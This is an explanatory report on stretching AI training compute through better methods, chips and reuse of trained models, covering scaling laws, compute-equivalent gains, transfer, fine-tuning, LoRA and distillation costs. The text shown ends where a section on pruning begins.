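# How far efficiency can stretch the compute used to train AI: better training, better chips and reuse of trained models

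## The compute limit and how relief from it is counted

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that uses artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer sets the parameters by working through examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on deep learning, and their progress has coincided with a steep rise in computing. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

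Money, chips and electricity limit how long such growth can last. Developers who reach those limits can try to get more out of the computing power they have. How much that helps depends on how fast the need for computing grows, and measuring it requires a common scale for very different kinds of savings.

### What training costs

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns by predicting text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the network calculates a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly these probabilities predict the token that actually follows. A second calculation runs backwards through the network to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss. A rule called the optimiser uses the results to adjust the parameters slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch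 of text. Developers judge a model by its loss on text not used in training, and lower is better. An image classifier learns in much the same way from labelled photographs.

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. For a language model a short rule gives the total. On the way forward, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the result joins a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter per token. The backward calculation needs two such multiply-and-add steps for each parameter, one to pass the error back to the layer before and one to find how the parameter itself should change. That adds four. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore

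C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another, which matters more when the texts are very long. In networks where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N is the number of these active parameters, so *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats training compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 350 days, and a hundred such chips would need about three and a half days. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute.

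Developers often don't disclose N and D, so Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, often has to estimate training compute. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which presents that database, describes two main methods. The first, which Epoch AI prefers, is to count operations, much as above. The second is to multiply the chips' peak speed by the running time and by an assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of threefold either way for estimates it labels confident and about 31-fold for those it labels speculative.

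What does the compute buy? A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. In its simplest form it reads

L = E + k × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, k and a are constants fitted to finished training runs, and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this kind to small language models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. The exponent a decides how expensive progress is. If it were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the reducible loss, and removing half of it would take 1,024 times the compute. Each further step of the same relative size costs the same multiple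 again, which is why spending has to grow exponentially for the loss to keep falling at a steady pace.

### The argument that deep learning would run out of compute

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known warning about this pattern, and it argues first from theory. Deep networks do well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training computation is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the number of examples. In statistical theory, the typical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data, four times the parameters and sixteen times the computation. If performance is measured as the inverse of error, computation grows at least as the fourth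 power of performance.

Thompson and colleagues used a small simulation to show why flexible models need so much computation. They set up a prediction problem with 1,000 candidate variables, of which only 10 mattered. A model restricted to the right ten needed 15 observations. A flexible model with all thousand needed 1,500 to predict as well, or 175 once the researchers added a penalty that pushes useless parameters towards zero. The penalty reduced the computation needed by much less than it reduced the data. On this account, deep learning needs so much computation because it is flexible enough to find patterns that no expert has specified.

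They describe the fourth power as a back-of-the-envelope bound. To see how computation has grown in practice, they gathered 1,058 research papers in five fields. The longest record was for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers score a model by the share of pictures it gets wrong. There, computation had grown as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. At the ninth power, halving the error multiplies the computation by 512, and across the interval the factor ranges from 128 to about 15,000. Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, which is a lot for a single cause but leaves more than half unexplained. The points on the curve are published models that differ in design as well as size, so the exponent describes the field's history more than how any one method behaves.

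Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting the best ImageNet error rate from 11.5%, where it stood at the time, to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computation. That meant going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ gigaflops (billions of FLOP), at a cost of around 100 billion dollars. The ninth power, which describes the computation for a single pass through the network, gives a factor of only about 1,800 for this 2.3-fold improvement (2.3⁹). The projection matches a steeper curve that they fitted to the "hardware burden" of the whole training run, meaning the number of processors times their speed times the running time. Its exponent on ImageNet was about 14, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 116,000. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and put the requirement at 10²⁷ gigaflops, ten trillion times the starting point. The same body of papers therefore supports a factor of 1,800, 100,000 or 10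 trillion, depending on the measure and the shape of the curve. The 100,000 is best read as a rough sign that the computation would cost far more than anyone in 2020 could pay.

Thompson and colleagues went through the remedies then on offer and found them too small:

- **Specialised chips.** Moving from general processors to graphics chips had given a speed-up of about 35 times by 2012, but specialisation brings diminishing returns, and analogue, optical and quantum machines had yet to displace the digital chip.
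- **Network compression.** Engineers remove connections from a trained network or store its numbers more coarsely. One recent method had cut computation twofold, and another had cut it eightfold on one particular language architecture. Much of this work makes a finished model cheaper to run and leaves the cost of training where it was.
- **Automated design and reuse.** Software can search for efficient architectures, and a model can carry over what it learned from one dataset to a similar one. The search itself meant training many models, and models lost accuracy on data unlike their training data. In one test, image recognition dropped by 45% when objects no longer appeared at their usual angles and in their usual poses.

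A factor of 2 or 8 is tiny compared with the required factor of 100,000. They expected that either deep learning would have to change fundamentally or researchers would turn to other kinds of machine learning. They saw some hope in the gap between the fourth power in theory and the ninth power in practice, which suggested that existing methods were wasteful.

Six years later, the prediction about money looks the least accurate. The 10¹⁹ gigaflops for 5% error equal 10²⁸ FLOP. As of December 2026, the highest estimate for any model, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly a tenth of the amount predicted to be prohibitive, and almost 10,000 times the 10²³ FLOP from which the projection started. The comparison is loose, because hardware burden counts what the chips could have done at full speed, and about half of the notable models have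 no estimate. Companies paid for this growth to build language models rather than image classifiers.

The ImageNet target has turned out to be a poor measure. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 test images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Among the images that do show such an object, about 8.6% of the labels are wrong. A flawless classifier would therefore have an error of at least 8.6% against the original labels, and could reach 5% only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models they tested, has an error of 8.7%. On images with a single label where the old and new annotations agree, its error is 3.1%. EffNet-L2, a network from about the time of the warning, already achieves 4.0% on those same images,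 so EVA-02's result does not refute the projection either. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would continue to require orders of magnitude more computation, but they underestimated how much of it the industry would buy.

### Counting a gain in units of compute

Results for compute-saving methods come in different units, such as test points, loss or hours of chip time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such results on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers first train a model as well as compute C allows and measure its performance. They then apply the new method at the same compute and measure again. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute needed to reach the better performance without the method.

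Their first example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small, specific dataset) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. The exact gain is unknown because nobody trained the series of plain models needed to measure it.

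The example also shows that a gain can depend heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but found none on many other language tests. More training compute tends to improve a model on most tasks, whereas tool use or fine-tuning may improve it on only a few. A gain of 20 on arithmetic is therefore as useful as 20 times the training compute only to a buyer who wants the model just for arithmetic.

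The gain from a new method can also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one does with C. If f is constant, the new method shifts the scaling curve sideways, and a gain measured on a small model holds for a large one. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A figure for the transformer's gain is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

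Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as the raw computation that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. If the model with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP uses a method with a gain of 2, its effective compute is 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, although the chips have done no extra work. A projection that assumes fixed methods leaves out such gains. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that better algorithms roughly doubled effective compute on ImageNet every year, with a wide interval from 25% to 215% growth.

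### From a gain to months of progress

A twofold gain sounds large. How large it is depends on how fast the field has been moving. Suppose that training compute has grown g-fold a year and then stops growing. To keep the earlier pace, effective compute would have to stand at g^t times the ceiling after t years. A method with gain G can supply this for as long as g^t is no larger than G. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the runway T, the extra time for which progress can keep its earlier pace:

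T = ln(G) / ln(g)

If compute keeps growing, the same T is the head start that the method gives over a rival without it. T grows with the logarithm of the gain, so a hundredfold gain lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. When two gains truly multiply, their values of T add.

Two growth rates serve as reference points, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated on 5 November 2026, gives both. Training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Applied to three sizes of gain, the formula yields:

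| Compute-equivalent gain | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 30 months |

The middle row agrees with the doubling times of 5.2 and 9 months that Epoch AI reports for the two trends. A method that saves a tenth of the compute gains three to five weeks at these rates. The 100,000-fold requirement of 2020 corresponds to about seven years at the faster rate.

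Both rates are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the fivefold growth, so a doubling covers between about 4.6 and 6 months of growth. Data on the newest closed models have also been thin since early 2025. Chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 before settling at the current rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. The 2.5-fold rate also applies only to new sales. The stock of installed chips about tripled in 2025, and its growth will approach 2.5-fold only if sales keep growing at their current rate.

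We keep two rates because frontier developers can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can hardly grow faster than the supply. Fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending, already close to a trillion dollars a year, to more than double annually.

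Other sources of compute growth are weakening too. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. On its trends page, Epoch AI nevertheless expects present trends to continue through 2030, so its publications don't settle when the slower rate will take over. A runway calculated at 5× growth a year suits forecasts for the next year or two, but 2.5× is the safer assumption after that.

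The formula can easily overstate how much time a new method adds. It treats the gain as a one-off addition to a trend in compute alone, but past progress came from both more compute and better methods. A method that only keeps up the usual rate of improvement is already part of that progress, so it adds no time. The full number of months applies only to gains beyond that rate.

### The order of the choices

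Developers can ease the compute limit by reusing trained models, training more efficiently and using better hardware. A developer with a fixed budget comes to these options roughly in that order. Avoiding training from scratch saves the most compute. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, so it is worth checking early whether an existing model can do most of the job. If none can, a trained model may still be the starting point or the teacher for a new one.

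A developer who does need a new training run must first choose the architecture and how to split compute between parameters and tokens, because these choices fix most of the compute the run needs under the 6 × N × D rule. The developer then chooses the data, followed by an optimiser and settings that suit the model and the data. After that, the developer chooses the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and works to keep the chips busy. These last two steps change how fast the machine carries out a run whose size is already fixed.

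Most developers buy new chips last, since they work for years with the hardware they own or rent. Gains from chips are also counted differently. A better chip lowers the price of each FLOP without changing the number in a training run, so its gain is the factor by which it raises operations per dollar. When money is the limit, the runway formula still works with that factor as G. But more cost-effective chips are one cause of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so the trend already includes an ordinary new generation of chips, just as it includes ordinary improvements in methods.

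## Adapting an existing model instead of training a new one

A developer who needs a model for one job, such as writing Python code, can often start from a base model, which has been trained on broad data but not yet adapted to particular uses. Researchers call this transfer learning, in which what a model learned from one kind of data carries over to another.

Adapting an existing model saves compute because a new network starts with random parameters. Before it can learn anything specific to the job, it has to learn which characters form words and how sentences fit together. A base model's parameters already contain much of this, so its loss on the new data starts lower, the optimiser has to move the parameters only a little, and fewer examples are enough. Under the 6 × N × D rule, training a model of the same size on a hundredth of the tokens takes a hundredth of the compute. Better base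 models also tend to be better starting points. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's loss is higher by a roughly constant amount on text unlike its training data, so progress on one kind of text carries over to the other.

### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving in units of data. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code in three ways: from scratch, after pretraining on ordinary text, and after pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. This quantity, the effective data transferred, follows a power law:

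D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters of Python. N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three are fitted constants:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

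The exponent β is the same in both rows, so it seems to depend on the architecture and the target data, not the pretraining data. Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of the distance between the pretraining data and the target data, with a smaller α meaning that the two are closer.

For a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is roughly 140 million characters. Pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data by about 470. The measured curves for this model put the factor nearer 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of about two in a single case. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only 1.5-fold and the multiplier drops to about 70, so pretraining helps most when fine-tuning data is scarce.

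The pretraining text ran to 24 billion characters, though, so it took about 170 characters of text to provide the same benefit as one character of Python. Using a pretrained model is still a good deal if someone else has paid for the pretraining, but a developer who had to pay for it, and had plenty of Python, would do better to train on Python directly.

The law holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of the amount needed to bring a model within about 1% of its best possible loss. They suggest that anyone deciding whether to collect more data first fine-tune on 1% and then 10% of the existing data, which takes little compute, and see how fast the loss falls.

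### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can hurt performance when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues found that models with a million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, ended up better if they started from scratch than if they had been pretrained. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. The researchers called this ossification, meaning that the parameters have settled into a state that further training can't easily change. They did little to optimize the fine-tuning settings, and left open whether better settings or larger models would remove the problem.

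Later work found the effect again and gave it a formula. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments on models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, many of them with a second stage of training on code or mathematics. With D₁ tokens in the first stage and D₂ in the second, the final loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

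The first factor makes a longer-trained base start the second stage at a lower loss. But log D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, where it makes each further token of new data reduce the loss by less. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted loss to pretraining steps and fine-tuning data without such a term. When Liew and Kato tried a formula of that kind, its prediction error was 43% higher on code and 92% higher on mathematics than that of their own formula. Their formula also implies that lightly trained bases should eventually overtake heavily trained ones, but they could not confirm this because random variation between runs was much larger than the difference.

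Ossification was first described as a problem that arises when there is a lot of new data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that long pretraining can also hurt when the fine-tuning set is small, as most are. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens performed up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. To find the cause, they added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, so any change to the parameters, including a useful one, destroys more of what a long-trained model has learned.

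Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens. Size seems to delay the problem without removing it. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation and tested at intervals how quickly each could learn Vietnamese. A 5-million-parameter model was getting slower from the first test on, after 40 billion tokens, while an 83-million-parameter model didn't start to slow until about 280 billion. The delay therefore grew more slowly than the model, with 17 times the parameters giving about 7 times the tokens. The losses in these experiments are small, a few percent at most in the OLMo case. They are a reason to compare several candidate bases on the actual job before choosing the one with the longest training, but hardly a reason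 to give up on reuse.

### What adaptation costs

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Its compute follows the usual rule, but it needs a lot of memory because the chips must hold the optimiser's running records as well as the model. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

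W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The product BA has the same shape as W, but at a rank r of 16 the two thin matrices hold only 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% of W. The compute falls by less than that. The input still has to pass through W, and the error still has to travel back through it. LoRA skips only the calculation of how W itself should change, so the 6 in the cost rule becomes slightly more than 4.

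In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, provided that it covered all layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. It learned more slowly once a dataset held more information than the thin matrices could store, and its performance fell more than full fine-tuning's with large batches. Models with equal scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices.

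Continued pretraining is used to add larger amounts of new data, typically billions of tokens, when a base model lacks knowledge of a field or is out of date. It works like the original pretraining but is shorter. The compute estimates below use the model from the previous section, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, and a chip that again sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The dataset sizes are illustrative.

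| Method | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 350 days |
| Continued pretraining | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 35 days |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes |
| LoRA | 10 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes |

Continued pretraining saves less compute when a model is updated continually. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated a 3-billion-parameter model with 114 monthly collections of web pages, from 2013 to 2024. It nearly matched a series of seven models trained from scratch, one roughly every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. That saving applies to a developer who needs an up-to-date model throughout the period. A developer who wanted only the final model could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continuous run used.

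Li and colleagues also found that the model forgot older pages badly unless they mixed old data into each update, a technique called replay. On fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch, replay made results worse because the old pages were no longer correct. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay can also help with the new task, and argues that for some tasks a base model need not have seen the relevant data in pretraining. The right amount of replay still has to be found by trial and error. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the mix during training, though its evidence is a single run for each condition.

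### Many rounds of training on one base

Reinforcement learning is further training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It can work with surprisingly few trainable parameters because each score carries only about one bit of information, though an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, and rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning in the experiment.

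Developers can therefore reuse the same base model repeatedly. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 before releasing a model with a fully retrained base in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*.

The best-documented case of a competitive product built on another developer's model is Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Composer 2 began with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and it has 1.04 trillion of them, with 32 billion active for any one token. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large body of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* recounts that the launch post did not mention Kimi.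 In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Two months later, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. On an independent coding index reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63, while the leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 67 and 65. A task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast version and $4.14 with Opus at its highest setting.

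Researchers disagree about whether the base model sets a ceiling on these gains. Some hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. If so, the average score should rise while the best of many attempts stays flat. Cursor saw both rise, which is evidence against a hard ceiling, at least for coding. But the base still matters a great deal. As Thinking Machines points out, a model that never earns a reward learns nothing from reinforcement learning. Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and the versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 was still 13 points behind GPT-5.5, which had a new base.

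### Time for followers and time for the frontier

Reuse spreads the cost of a frontier model over many users, but someone still has to pay for the next one. After building two models on Kimi K2.5, for example, Cursor began training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. A commercial partnership like Moonshot's may return some money to the base model's developer, but a developer that publishes its weights can't easily charge everyone who uses them.

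The runway must therefore be calculated separately for the frontier and for followers, who build on other developers' models. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, so a follower who needs only fine-tuning gets a gain of over 100× compared with repeating the original run. By the runway formula, that is worth nearly three years of growth at 5× a year, or five years at 2.5×. The gain brings the follower to about the level of the base model, and the follower can repeat it only when someone releases a better base model.

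A follower trying to compete with the leaders saves far less. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into Cursor's own training and reinforcement learning. The reused base model accounted for the other 15%, so it stretched Cursor's compute by a factor of 1.18, which is worth five weeks at the faster rate and nine at the slower. Cursor also avoided the time and risk of building a trillion-parameter base, which may have mattered more than the compute it saved.

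At the frontier, reuse means building several releases on a developer's own base model. Suppose training the base takes as much compute as each later round of training. Five releases on one base then use six units of compute instead of ten, a gain of 1.7×. That equals about four months of growth in training compute at 5× a year, or seven months at 2.5×. Leading developers already work this way, so much of the gain is part of the existing trend and adds no new time. When they need a new base model, adapting the old one gives them almost no extra time.

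## Making a new model out of a trained one

Fine-tuning leaves a model's size and architecture unchanged. A developer may want a different model, such as a smaller one that takes less compute to run or a larger one with more capacity. An existing model can still save training compute, because the developer can use its outputs as training targets and its parameters as a starting point.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

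In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Ordinary text shows the student only the token that came next, whereas a teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the phrase "the beginning of a beautiful" and a missing last word. BERT, an early language model from Google, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "future", "story" and "world", which also make sense.

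The usual distillation loss for one token is

L = −τ² × Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Both models divide their raw scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities.

Suppose τ is 1 and only three words are possible. The teacher gives "day" a probability of 0.6, "life" 0.3 and "story" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the text continues with "day", the ordinary loss is −ln(0.4), or 0.92, and it reaches zero only when the student gives "day" a probability of 1. The distillation loss is 0.99, and its minimum is 0.90, where the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. On this example, ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "life" towards zero, while distillation pushes it towards 0.3. Ordinary training would eventually produce similar probabilities,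 since "life" does sometimes follow in other text, but it would need many more examples.

Raising τ to 2 turns the teacher's probabilities into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the less likely words count for more. It also weakens the training signal by a factor of about τ², so the loss includes a factor of τ² to compensate. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends averaging this loss with the ordinary one, because when a student can't match its teacher exactly, it helps to err towards the correct answer.

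Training a student to imitate the teacher's probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores and, in the simplest case, a shared vocabulary. Training it on the teacher's written answers requires only text. This text gives the student one chosen token at each position instead of the full set of probabilities, but the developer has to obtain it only once and can use it to train any number of students.

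With either method, the student may learn entirely from text it did not write. When people use it, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that the training examples never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, the teacher calculates how probable each token was, and training makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher rates as improbable. This takes more compute per example, since the student has to keep writing new answers and the teacher has to score them.

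On-policy methods often reverse the loss as well. The formula above weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for missing tokens the teacher rates as likely. The reversed loss weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for producing tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the reversed loss suits instruction-following better, but the ordinary loss worked best in the paper's own tests on base models.

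### Counting the teacher's cost

DistilBERT is the best-known early case. Sanh and colleagues halved the number of layers in BERT and distilled the original into the smaller model, which has 66 million parameters instead of 110 million. It averaged 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. Training it took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*.

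The 3% figure is doubtful, and Sanh and colleagues don't state it. They report training DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours and compare this with RoBERTa, a different model, which took 1,024 chips for a day. The figure probably comes from that comparison, since DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are about 3% of RoBERTa's 24,576. It also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, as the newsletter acknowledges for distillation in general.

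The 97% is an average, and some scores fell further. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score dropped from 69.3 to 59.9. The student also started with a copy of every second layer of BERT, so it didn't learn everything from the teacher's outputs. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the average score by 3.7 points, more than removing any one part of the training loss did.

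Extending the 6 × N × D rule gives the full cost of distillation:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens, while the teacher has N_T parameters and was trained on D_T tokens. The first term is the compute for the student's training, the second is for the teacher's forward pass over the student's text, and the third is for the teacher's own training. For a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion, the terms are 6 × 10²⁰, 1.4 × 10²¹ and 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is 13 times the compute used for the student's training, so the same compute could have trained the student directly on 1.3 trillion tokens.

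Earlier results conflicted on whether the teacher is worth it. Distillation had improved several model families, including Google's Gemma, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that it produced weaker models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues investigated the question in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they kept a few teachers fixed and varied the students, and in others they did the reverse. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. In this formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

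If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up because the distilled student learns to imitate an imperfect teacher. If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher is used to train several students or is useful as a product itself.

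### Teachers that are too strong, wrong or off limits

A better teacher can produce a worse student. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher lowered the student's loss at first, but past a certain point the loss rose again because the stronger teacher's probabilities were harder for the student to imitate. This effect, called the capacity gap, depends on how well each model can learn as well as on its size. A developer with several teachers to choose from should therefore try others besides the strongest. When the compute budget must also cover the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because running a large one over so much text takes a lot of compute.

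Students also inherit their teachers' errors. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a teacher's biases pass to the student even when the distillation text is unbiased. Learning from a teacher's written answers carries the same risk, because training doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a correct answer unless the developer checks the answers first.

The strongest teachers are often closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, usually sell text without the full probabilities, and commonly forbid customers to train competing models on it. How much distillation has helped their rivals is disputed. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that distillation may partly explain how the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months. It also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain why Chinese models have caught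 up.

### Cutting a large model down

DistilBERT depends on layers inherited from its teacher, which suggests keeping as much of the teacher as possible. Pruning removes the least useful parts of a trained network, and distillation then trains what remains to recover lost performance. Nvidia's Minitron models are the main example.

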